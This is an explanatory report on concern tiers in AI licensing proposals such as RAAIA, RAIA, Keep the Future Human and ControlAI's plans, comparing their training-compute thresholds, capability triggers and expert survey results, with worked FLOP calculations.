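# Concern tiers in AI licensing bills drafted by safety advocates

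## What the drafts are and how a tiered license works

AI licensing bills are proposed laws that would require a company to get official permission before it trains or releases certain AI models. Between early 2024 and the spring of 2025, advocates who fear that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control wrote several such proposals, most of them for the United States. Most of the proposals sort models by likely danger into classes, called concern tiers. A developer's duties increase with each tier, from none at the bottom to a permit requirement or an outright ban at the top. No legislature has passed any of the proposals.

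Two of the proposals are model legislation, which is complete bill text that an outside group writes for lawmakers to adopt or adapt. It has no legal force. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit, wrote both: the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) and the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA). In *Model Legislation* (2025), the group offered its text as a template that congressional offices could use in full or in small part, with or without the group's name attached. The other proposals are plans and briefs, which describe a law without writing out its clauses.

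The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, went through RAAIA section by section in *RTFB*. He welcomed a bill detailed enough to argue over but complained that it left many of the hardest numbers to an agency that did not yet exist. This report relies on his reading for RAAIA's clauses and on the group's own announcements for RAIA.

### What a license adds

The AI safety laws that American states have passed so far rely on disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Both laws require developers to report safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White). Officials learn from these reports what has gone wrong, but the company still decides whether to release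 the model.

Lawsuits come later still, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that ordinary negligence suits are a poor fit for AI. Fault is hard to trace because many parties may contribute to a dangerous system and nobody fully understands how it works. Cases take years, and the likely fines would be trivial for the largest companies. Aguirre would make liability much stricter but still add licensing, because the threat of paying damages may not deter companies.

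Under a licensing system, an activity is unlawful until a regulator approves it, and the developer has to supply the evidence. That evidence is often a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Aguirre compares this with aviation and medicines, which the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration regulate in the United States.

The leading AI companies also disagree over the power to block deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart. Under OpenAI's, an evaluator would examine models but could not block their deployment. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, which is much closer to a license.

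Opponents object most to having to get permission first. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called RAAIA an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is government censorship before publication. Mowshowitz attributed the criticism to habit, saying such critics say the same of nearly every bill. His complaint about the critics is fair, but it does not rebut the constitutional objection.

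### Training compute, FLOP and open weights

Nearly all the drafts use the amount of computing used to train a model as at least one test of whether it needs a license. Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights until it scores well on some task. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute.

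Drafters write these totals as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. By Aguirre's rough figures, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips together run at 10^18 FLOP per second. To perform 10^25 operations, they would need 10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days of running continuously.

Drafters favor compute because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and because the chips are expensive and come from few suppliers. Danger is much harder to measure in advance. Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

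Governments had already tried compute thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces the first one in force to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also includes one, as did California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot then switch the model off, as it could if the weights were private, because it cannot recall the copies other people have made. RAAIA states that an open model might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later proves dangerous. Open weights are therefore an awkward case for any license whose conditions assume that the holder still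 controls the model.

### Why use several tiers

A law could set a single threshold for training compute and require a permit for every model above it. A low threshold would make small firms and university groups apply for permission to build harmless models, while a high one would leave unexpectedly dangerous models below it without oversight. Extra tiers let drafters impose light duties where the danger is uncertain and reserve heavier ones for models that show signs of being dangerous.

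RAAIA is the clearest example of a tiered license. Training compute determines a model's starting tier, and test results can move it up. A model whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP starts as low-concern, and its developer has no obligations. At or above that figure, a model is normally medium-concern, and its developer must register a training plan in advance and then test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any of a set of benchmarks named in the bill, it becomes high-concern, and the developer must stop training and report the result. The developer then needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment.

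Aguirre sorts models mainly by three properties: autonomy (acting without close supervision), generality (handling tasks it was not specifically trained for) and intelligence (matching human experts). The more of these a model has in strong form, the higher its tier. Aguirre intends this to give developers a reason to leave out at least one property. A company could build a highly intelligent but narrow scientific tool, or a broad assistant that takes no action by itself, and face lighter rules than it would for a system that combined all three.

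Aguirre's own examples show how much a system's tier depends on definitions. He lists OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, as strong only in generality, which puts it in the second-lowest tier. He lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Read literally, the scheme would require DeepMind to register MuZero before training, but would require nothing of OpenAI for GPT-4 until deployment.

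Each added tier needs another boundary that someone has to define. RAAIA leaves its highest tier undefined and would give the new agency 12 months to define an extremely high-concern system and 30 months to write the rules for deploying one. Mowshowitz thought the bill should have offered at least a provisional definition, since without one nobody can tell whether the tier would cover far too much or almost nothing.

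### The drafts in order of date

The earliest document is Gladstone AI's action plan of early 2024, a 284-page report which the US State Department commissioned. It drew on conversations with more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories. On 11 March 2024 the Center for AI Policy posted RAAIA on its website and, in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), matched the bill to the plan's fourth "line of effort", but said it did not agree with every suggestion in the plan.

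RAAIA formally launched on 9 April with *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill, written for Congress, would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to run the permit system. It also covered hardware monitoring, liability, whistleblowers and emergency powers. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, argued that private AI companies lack the incentives to fully address the risk on their own.

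ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the security risks of advanced AI, wrote *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) for policymakers in any country. Its first phase is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks) for 20 years. This phase includes national licensing and outright bans on certain kinds of system. Later phases would set up international institutions and then develop powerful AI under human control.

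Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* on 5 March 2025 as a personal essay for general readers. It argues for closing the "gates" to AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence, while still allowing powerful tools. Tiered licensing is one of its four proposed measures, along with compute accounting, compute caps and stricter liability. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks its central international body and categorical bans would take more political will than graduated rules.

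ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* condenses the group's licensing scheme into a few pages for national governments. It proposes turning the AI safety institutes that several countries had set up into independent regulators. The British edition ties the training license to commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The American edition drops that condition, renames the institute the AI Security Institute, and puts it under a bipartisan panel of commissioners modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission. ControlAI sent much the same scheme to the White House on 14 March 2025 in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025).

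RAIA came out on 29 April 2025 and is narrower than its predecessor. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempts makers of narrow AI and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Covered developers would need independent auditors to vouch for their safeguards before a federal office issued a deployment permit. The group admitted that this was ambitious compared with what Congress was then discussing, but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" that would protect humanity.

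The spending threshold makes coverage depend on the company instead of the model. Two months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued generally for rules of this type, triggered by, for example, a developer's total yearly spending on AI research or compute. RAIA's threshold, which counts training costs, is a narrower version of this idea.

### How the schemes compare

These documents use the word "tier" in different ways. Only RAAIA uses the labels low, medium, high and extremely high concern. Aguirre numbers his risk tiers from RT-0 to RT-4. In ControlAI's "three-tiered" licensing system, the tiers are separate licenses for training a large model, running a large data center, and building an application on a licensed model. One company might need all three. ControlAI also lists prohibitions that apply even to models too small to need a license.

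| Draft | What sorts the models | Levels | Lowest level requires | Highest level requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA, April 2024 | Training compute at first, then capability | Four concern tiers | Nothing | Deployment rules that the agency has yet to write |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | Compute, plus a list of banned capabilities | No graded tiers; licenses and bans | No license, though the bans apply | Banned |
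| *Keep the Future Human*, March 2025 | Autonomy, generality and intelligence, with compute marking the top tier | Five, RT-0 to RT-4 | Nothing | Banned until an international agreement lifts the compute cap |
| ControlAI's regulator briefs, in use by March 2025 | The activity and its compute, plus a list of banned capabilities | Three kinds of license and a list of prohibitions | No license, though the prohibitions apply | Banned |
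| RAIA, April 2025 | The developer's spending on training, and whether the AI is general-purpose | One line: covered or exempt | Nothing | Independent audit and a deployment permit |

### What became of them

The Center for AI Policy closed soon after its second bill. In a public appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that its usual donors had turned it down and that it would have to shut within 30 days unless new money arrived, but not enough did. The group's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, reported from its "last normal week" that staff had just finished estimating what the model legislation would cost government and industry. The closure left RAIA without its drafters in Washington to revise or defend it.

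The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress in 2026 but not law, also uses tiers, dividing developers into three categories by training compute, revenue and spending. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, their duties rise from transparency and incident reports to continuous assessment by a licensed outside body, and only about five companies would fall into the top category.

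## Choosing the compute thresholds

The drafts' training thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the consequences of crossing them differ widely. RAAIA places models above its threshold under observation, while Aguirre's draft makes models above its threshold illegal. RAIA uses spending instead of compute.

### The numbers and what they trigger

Mowshowitz quotes RAAIA's figure from the bill's definitions. ControlAI gives its figures in the American edition of its regulator brief. Aguirre's figures come from the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, where he offers them as one example of how a limit could work. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives bill *The Frontier Act* (2026), as of July.

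| Draft | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Medium concern: a registered training plan and monthly tests |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Training license |
| ControlAI | 10^17 FLOP per second | Compute license for the data center or cloud provider |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | Registration of the training run |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP per second | Remote permission for a cluster of chips to keep computing |
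| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Ban on training |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 FLOP per second | Ban on running the model |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Status as a frontier model |

RAAIA defines high concern without a FLOP figure, so developers have no number to check in advance. The definition covers systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, and also systems with abilities "at or very near the frontier of AI development". Compute still matters because the largest training runs usually produce the frontier models.

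ControlAI's threshold for hardware speed is much stricter than its threshold for training. A data center would need a license once it had about 100 H100 chips, based on Aguirre's rough figure of 10^18 FLOP per second for 1,000 of them. At that speed, it would take 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to perform the 10^25 operations that require a training license. ControlAI's third license, for applications, has no numerical threshold.

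Aguirre's two caps are more closely matched. A cluster running at his cap of 10^20 FLOP per second, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, would reach his other cap, 10^27 FLOP, in about 116 days. He also uses the caps to define a safe harbor from strict liability for models trained and run at no more than a tenth of either cap.

His registration rule for large runs does not quite match his tiers, however. The tiers would have required nothing of OpenAI before it trained GPT-4, but outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI would have had to register under the registration rule. A legislator who wanted to use the scheme would have to decide which rule prevails.

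The Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's organization, relied more on compute in an earlier table. Its *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the third level, which covered systems with the potential for major harm. In Aguirre's 2025 version, the third and fourth levels depend on what a system can do, and only the top level includes a FLOP number.

### A worked example

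A developer can estimate training compute before training starts with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

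Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The next table compares this model with a smaller and a larger one trained on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | Training compute | RAAIA starting tier | ControlAI training license | Aguirre registration | Share of Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Low concern | No | No | 0.07% |
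| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Medium concern | No | No | 0.6% |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Medium concern | Yes | Yes | 3.6% |

The middle model would not need ControlAI's training license, but the compute license would almost certainly affect the company that trains it. Training the model on hardware just below the data-center threshold would take about two years. Training it faster would require a larger cluster, whose operator must have a license and know who its customers are. A company could train the smallest model in under three months on a cluster that doesn't need a license.

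Reaching Aguirre's cap takes a far larger effort. A model with 2 trillion parameters would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens.

For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used per token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who counted every parameter would get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly require the developer to get a training license under ControlAI's scheme.

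### Where the numbers come from

Ideally, a drafter would find the amount of compute at which models become dangerous and set the threshold just below it. Scaling laws, the mathematical relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, help only partly. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, more compute reduces a model's prediction errors fairly smoothly. Practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are partly a product of how the tests are scored, but either way nobody can use a scaling law to determine how much compute would let a model help build a weapon.

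Many drafters have looked at existing models instead and set the line near or above the largest of them. President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 FLOP when no model on the market had reached it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act have since used the same number. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, says that definitions of this kind have "no strong technical basis". ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 is also the one above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, although European developers do not need a license to exceed it.

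*Defense in Depth*, Gladstone AI's action plan (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), offers a method that does not depend on the current state of the industry. It is based on the "AI breakout timeline", which is how long someone starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the best in existence. Emergency planners work out how much warning the government needs, and the regulator sets its thresholds accordingly. The plan's example aims for 18 months to a GPT-4 equivalent under worst-case assumptions.

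A simplified calculation shows how to convert a training time into a compute threshold, using illustrative inputs that are not Gladstone's. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Doing that in 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, requires 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 440 H100s. With fewer chips, training would take longer than 18 months.

A worst-case version would also assume that the newcomer has better algorithms than OpenAI had. The Institute for Law & AI cites research finding that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Two doublings in 18 months would cut the required compute to a quarter and lower the hardware limit to about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP per second. This is very close to ControlAI's data-center threshold. ControlAI does not explain in its brief how it arrived at that figure, so the match may be a coincidence.

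The thresholds need to be self-consistent, meaning that the hardware limit and the training limit protect the same amount of warning time. Otherwise, the weaker limit determines the level of protection. For example, if the law required a license to train a GPT-4 equivalent but let anyone buy 5,000 H100s without one, the owner of those chips could, by the same calculation, secretly train the model in about seven weeks.

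Gladstone's example numbers drew more attention than its method. The second tier started at 10^23 FLOP, the third at 10^24 and the fourth at 10^25, and the plan treated fourth-tier models as too risky to develop for the time being. GPT-4, which had been on sale for a year, was above the fourth-tier threshold. Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, replied to critics that the numbers were examples, not recommendations. He said they were meant to show how to calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that any concrete figure could be out of date within months. The plan's summary supports him. In it, Harris and his colleagues write that they expect regulators to set their own thresholds.

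Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought that readers would treat any printed number as a proposal, so the plan should have used figures its authors would choose. He has a point. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends mostly on which reference model and warning time someone chooses. With GPT-4 as the reference, the plan would have focused on delaying a capability that companies were already selling.

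### What counts toward the total

Two drafts could set the same compute threshold and still cover different models, because there is no agreed way to measure training compute. According to the Institute for Law & AI, published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning, which is further training to improve the model or adapt it to particular tasks.

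RAAIA's phrase "final training run" resembles this convention. A company can calculate the figure from its own records, but the wording leaves several ways to stay under the threshold. For example, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then train it again on new data with the same amount. Its training would total 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but neither run would reach 10^24.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a larger gap. The 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example would start as low-concern even if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP had generated all of its training text. RAAIA requires low-concern systems to lack capabilities likely to pose major security risks, so the agency might have grounds to move such a model to a higher tier. But the monthly tests that might reveal those capabilities do not apply to low-concern systems.

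Aguirre tries to close these gaps by counting everything in a model's "compute causal graph", the set of all earlier computations that could have changed a given output. This includes training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If another AI model produced some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to a point where a human significantly changed the input. A teacher model's compute therefore counts toward the total for a model distilled from it, and a base model's compute counts toward the total for a model fine-tuned from it.

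Even this rule has exceptions that a company could use. Compute spent on trial models does not count if people look at the results and discard them. A lab could train 20 candidates at 8 × 10^25 FLOP each and have its staff pick the best. It would have spent 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, well past the cap, but only 8 × 10^25 would count. Similarly, a company could use the human cutoff by generating a huge body of text with a powerful model, paying people to edit it, and arguing that the edits were significant enough to reset the count.

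The rule can also count too much compute. If a university trained a tiny model on text from two legal commercial systems that each used 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a literal reading would assign the tiny model 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and ban it. The university might not know this, because it couldn't see the companies' training records and ordinary web pages now contain a good deal of AI-written text. Aguirre says the usual total is good enough for a single network trained on human-created data, but few developers can now be sure that their data is human-created.

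He caps the running of a model at 10^20 FLOP per second, and treats the rate for a model in steady use as roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. But a popular chatbot runs as many separate copies that serve different people, and the appendix does not specify whether to count them together or separately. If they count together, the cap restricts how many customers a company can serve. If they count separately, it would hardly affect how chatbots are run today.

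Laws and bills in force or under debate mostly fall between RAAIA and Aguirre:

- The EU's AI Act adds up the compute from all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.
- California's vetoed SB 1047 treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a derivative of the original if they used less.
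- SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the original run and later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act counts the original run along with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other substantial changes.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes a clause in an earlier text of the RAISE Act that addressed distillation by extending coverage to smaller models derived from large ones. The group's later chart describes the scopes of the New York and California laws as identical apart from a few qualifiers about location and academic research, which suggests that the clause was dropped. The definition in the House bill does not mention distillation. Adding a similar clause to RAAIA would close its largest gap without requiring anyone to trace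 a model's whole ancestry.

### How many models are above each line

When the Center for AI Policy posted RAAIA in March 2024, outside estimates put only a few models above 10^25 FLOP, including GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and, barely, Inflection AI's Inflection-2. By October 2025, estimates reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put only a few models above 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Carnegie expected other major developers to pass that level soon.

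The compute used for leading models grew about tenfold in 19 months. This fits the longer trend from 2010 to May 2024, when it grew by a factor of four to five each year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months.

The first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If growth continued at the same rate, the largest training runs would have reached 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's cap, between July and October 2026. This is an extrapolation, and cost, chip supply and the difficulty of making so many processors work together could all have slowed the trend. But the cap, which was several times larger than any known training run when he published it, now looks close to the frontier, and training runs may already have exceeded it.

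The number of models below the frontier grows quickly. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each tenfold lower threshold reaches the same count about a year and a half earlier, some 30 models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 and 10^24 by around the start of 2024. By this rough estimate, RAAIA's medium-concern tier already included dozens of models when the bill appeared and would include more than 200 by early 2027.

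The Center for Data Innovation argues that this defeats the purpose of a threshold meant to catch a handful of systems. That is true if the aim is to watch the few companies at the frontier, because a fixed number of FLOP gradually takes in too many others. But if the aim is to watch every model that could do a certain kind of damage, 200 such models are a bigger problem than five, and a regulator has no reason to exempt the later ones. A fixed threshold serves this second aim badly because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The Carnegie Endowment cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models in October 2025 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, although US government tests indicated that they carried some risk.

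### The dispute over 10^24

Mowshowitz supports the structure of RAAIA, including the rising tiers and the permits for dangerous models, but thinks its threshold for medium concern is too low. He calls such decisions "talking price". He thinks the law will probably have to impose heavy burdens one day, but that it did not yet need to in 2024, and that drafters who ask for too much too early risk a backlash.

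His own preferred numbers are not entirely consistent. A few weeks earlier, in response to Gladstone's examples, he had suggested raising the second tier to 10^24, where RAAIA's second tier starts. He wanted the third tier to begin at 10^25 or, more realistically, 10^26. He thought 10^27 was the lowest threshold anyone could sensibly propose for an outright ban, and that 10^28 was more likely.

A reader of that earlier critique argued that thresholds should start low. Algorithms keep improving, the reader said, so any threshold protects people less each year, and regulators are very unlikely ever to lower it. They therefore have to set it well below the level that looks dangerous today, perhaps even low enough to rule out GPT-4. The reader admitted that many people would find this ridiculous, and expected rules based on compute to gain a few years at best. Another reader added that a legal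 limit on FLOP would itself push researchers to use each FLOP more efficiently.

This argument is strongest for thresholds that trigger a ban or a license, because setting one too high lets a dangerous model through with no check at all. RAAIA's threshold triggers only registration and testing, and the tests can move a model to a higher tier whatever its compute, so a modest error in either direction does less harm. The argument also depends on the threshold being hard to change, but RAAIA gives its agency some power to revise technical definitions.

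Cost is the better guide to whether 10^24 is too low. At Aguirre's rate of about 10^15 FLOP per second per H100, a run of that size takes around 280,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $560,000. Chips never run at full speed throughout a run, so the true cost might be twice that or more, but a small startup or a well-funded university group could still afford it. At the same price, a run at ControlAI's training threshold would cost at least $5.6 million, and one at Aguirre's cap at least $560 million.

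The Center for AI Policy itself seems to have come to favor a higher threshold. A year later, RAIA set its threshold at $1 billion in spending, hundreds of times the cost of a training run at RAAIA's threshold. The comparison is loose because RAIA requires the developers it covers to get a permit, but the startup that had to register and test its model every month under the earlier bill would have had no duties under the later one.

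### What experts think of compute thresholds

The broadest evidence of expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), a joint project of researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. They invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI policy specialists, and the other 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them.

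Survey participants' answers varied most on whether some thresholds should use training compute. The average was 0.28, close to neutral. Participants supported thresholds based on capabilities much more strongly, with an average of 1.13.

They were clearer about how a government should use compute, if at all. They agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (an average of 1.20), and gave weaker support to using it to pick out systems for closer examination (0.68). They thought a company whose model crosses a compute threshold should carry out further risk assessments (0.97) and notify an independent public body (0.79).

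RAAIA's 10^24 FLOP threshold is close to what these experts favored, since it triggers registration and testing and bases the more serious decisions on capability. Aguirre's cap is furthest from what they favored, because it makes any run above 10^27 FLOP illegal whatever the model can do. He could answer that a ban has to apply before anyone knows what the model can do, and that compute is the only thing a regulator can measure at that point. The survey did not include this argument.

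The experts offered little guidance on the number of tiers. They leaned against a single compute threshold (-0.53), but were almost neutral about having at least two (0.24). Nearly 14% answered "I don't know" to the second statement, the highest share in the survey, and another 24% neither agreed nor disagreed.

Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation, which drew 45 participants. Of those, 26 said regulators should combine compute with other kinds of threshold, three thought compute was enough, and four strongly opposed using it. The most common complaint, from 25 people, was that compute is a poor stand-in for risk. Fourteen worried that the thresholds would soon be out of date.

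People who worked in the private sector were less supportive. They averaged -0.17 on using compute to select systems for further examination, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. Only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector came from private companies, so the overall averages may understate the resistance a bill would meet from industry. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, which its designers acknowledge may have nudged people toward accepting them. None of the 98 statements specified a number of FLOP, so the results cannot settle whether 10^24 is too low.

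## Capability tests that override compute

Three of the drafts supplement their compute thresholds with a test of what a model can do, the kind of threshold preferred by the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed. RAAIA uses benchmark scores, Aguirre counts three broad properties, and ControlAI lists things no AI system may do, whatever its size.

### How compute thresholds misplace models

As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models each year without crossing a threshold fixed in FLOP. GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute as RAAIA's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, they would make up that difference in about 40 months, or 4.4 doublings. At that rate, by the middle of 2026 a developer could have trained a model as good as GPT-4 with less than 10^24 FLOP, and the model would have started in RAAIA's lowest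 tier. The rate is an average, so the date could easily be off by a year.

Capability also depends on what happens after training. Aguirre describes how developers connect a model to tools, or have it work through a problem many times before it answers. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56%. Its later o1 and o3 models, which take longer on each question, scored 78% and 88%. Human experts average about 70%. Some of the gain came from extra training, but o3 also used a lot of compute to answer. Aguirre estimates that it used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP per puzzle on another test, ARC-AGI. At the upper figure, a thousand puzzles would take 10^25 FLOP, as much as ControlAI lets a developer use for training without a license.

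Compute thresholds also catch harmless models. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal note, lists the main influences on a model's FLOP count: the model's size, architecture and training method, and the size and type of its training data. None of these shows whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A company could train a very large weather model that was useful only for forecasting.

California's legislators tried to correct for both kinds of error, but at different times. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how SB 1047 changed. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. This performance clause would have brought in efficient small models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation,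 legislators removed the clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded large models that had become cheap to train.

The European Union's AI Act still considers both compute and capabilities, since the European Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities even if it falls below the Act's compute threshold. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model only by the number of operations used to train it, so a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not count.

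As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, a developer usually can't measure a model's capabilities until after training. Capability is therefore a good basis for deciding whether to release a model but a poor one for deciding whether to let training begin.

### RAAIA's definitions and its 80% trigger

RAAIA defines its tiers by capability and uses compute only to decide where a model starts. Mowshowitz quotes the definitions, which the table condenses.

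| Tier | Capability | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | None that is likely to pose major security risks | Less than 10^24 FLOP |
| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring at least one that could pose major security risks | At least 10^24 FLOP, unless a higher tier applies |
| High concern | At least one that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | None |
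| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define | None |

The medium tier is for models that might surprise their developers. The bill's examples are systems that could speed up work on biological weapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents if they turned out somewhat more powerful or harder to control than expected.

The frontier half of the high-concern definition is meant for models so advanced that nobody fully understands the threats they pose. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls such a test "epistemic" and compares it with American chemicals law, which requires a license to manufacture any substance that isn't on a government list of known ones. This kind of test adjusts as the technology advances, because models stop counting as frontier models once better ones appear. But a model doesn't become safer when a competitor overtakes it, so RAAIA also needs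 a test that doesn't depend on how a model compares with others.

Under the benchmark trigger, a medium-concern model that scores 80% on any one listed benchmark must stop training and becomes high-concern. Mowshowitz does not name the benchmarks in his review, but the trigger's effect depends heavily on which ones are listed. By early 2025, o3 had scored 88% on GPQA Diamond and 85% on ARC-AGI, but only 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Either of the first two would have made o3 high-concern, while a list with only FrontierMath would have left it in the medium tier.

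A model can also reach an exact cutoff by chance. Suppose a model answers 77% of a benchmark's questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 200 questions, it has about an 18% chance of scoring 80% or more. If its developer tests it with new questions every month, it has roughly a 70% chance of reaching that score at least once in six months, even if it never improves. A test with 2,000 questions would cut the chance per test to less than 0.1%. The agency would need to set a minimum length for each test and decide whether the developer could repeat it before stopping an expensive training run.

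Monthly testing may also be too infrequent. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, based on Aguirre's rough figure for chip speed. A developer with that much hardware could start and finish a very large run between two tests, so the next test would come too late to stop the training. The developer would still need permits to keep and deploy the model.

Before training starts, the developer must also register the scores it expects the finished model to get. Mowshowitz found this odd, since the model doesn't exist yet, but the forecast could still be useful. If a developer predicts 50% and the model reaches 75%, the regulator learns that the developer doesn't understand its own system well, even though the model has not set off the trigger.

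### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre doesn't use exam scores. In the appendix that sets out his tiers, he defines what it means for a system to be strong in each of three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts if someone could easily modify it to do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
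- **Generality:** the system has a wide range of uses, handles tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but image generators do not.
- **Intelligence:** the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's o3 qualifies, as does AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

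The number of strong properties gives the tier, except at the top:

| Risk tier | What puts a system there |
|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three |
| RT-2 | Strong in two |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three |
| RT-4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second in operation |

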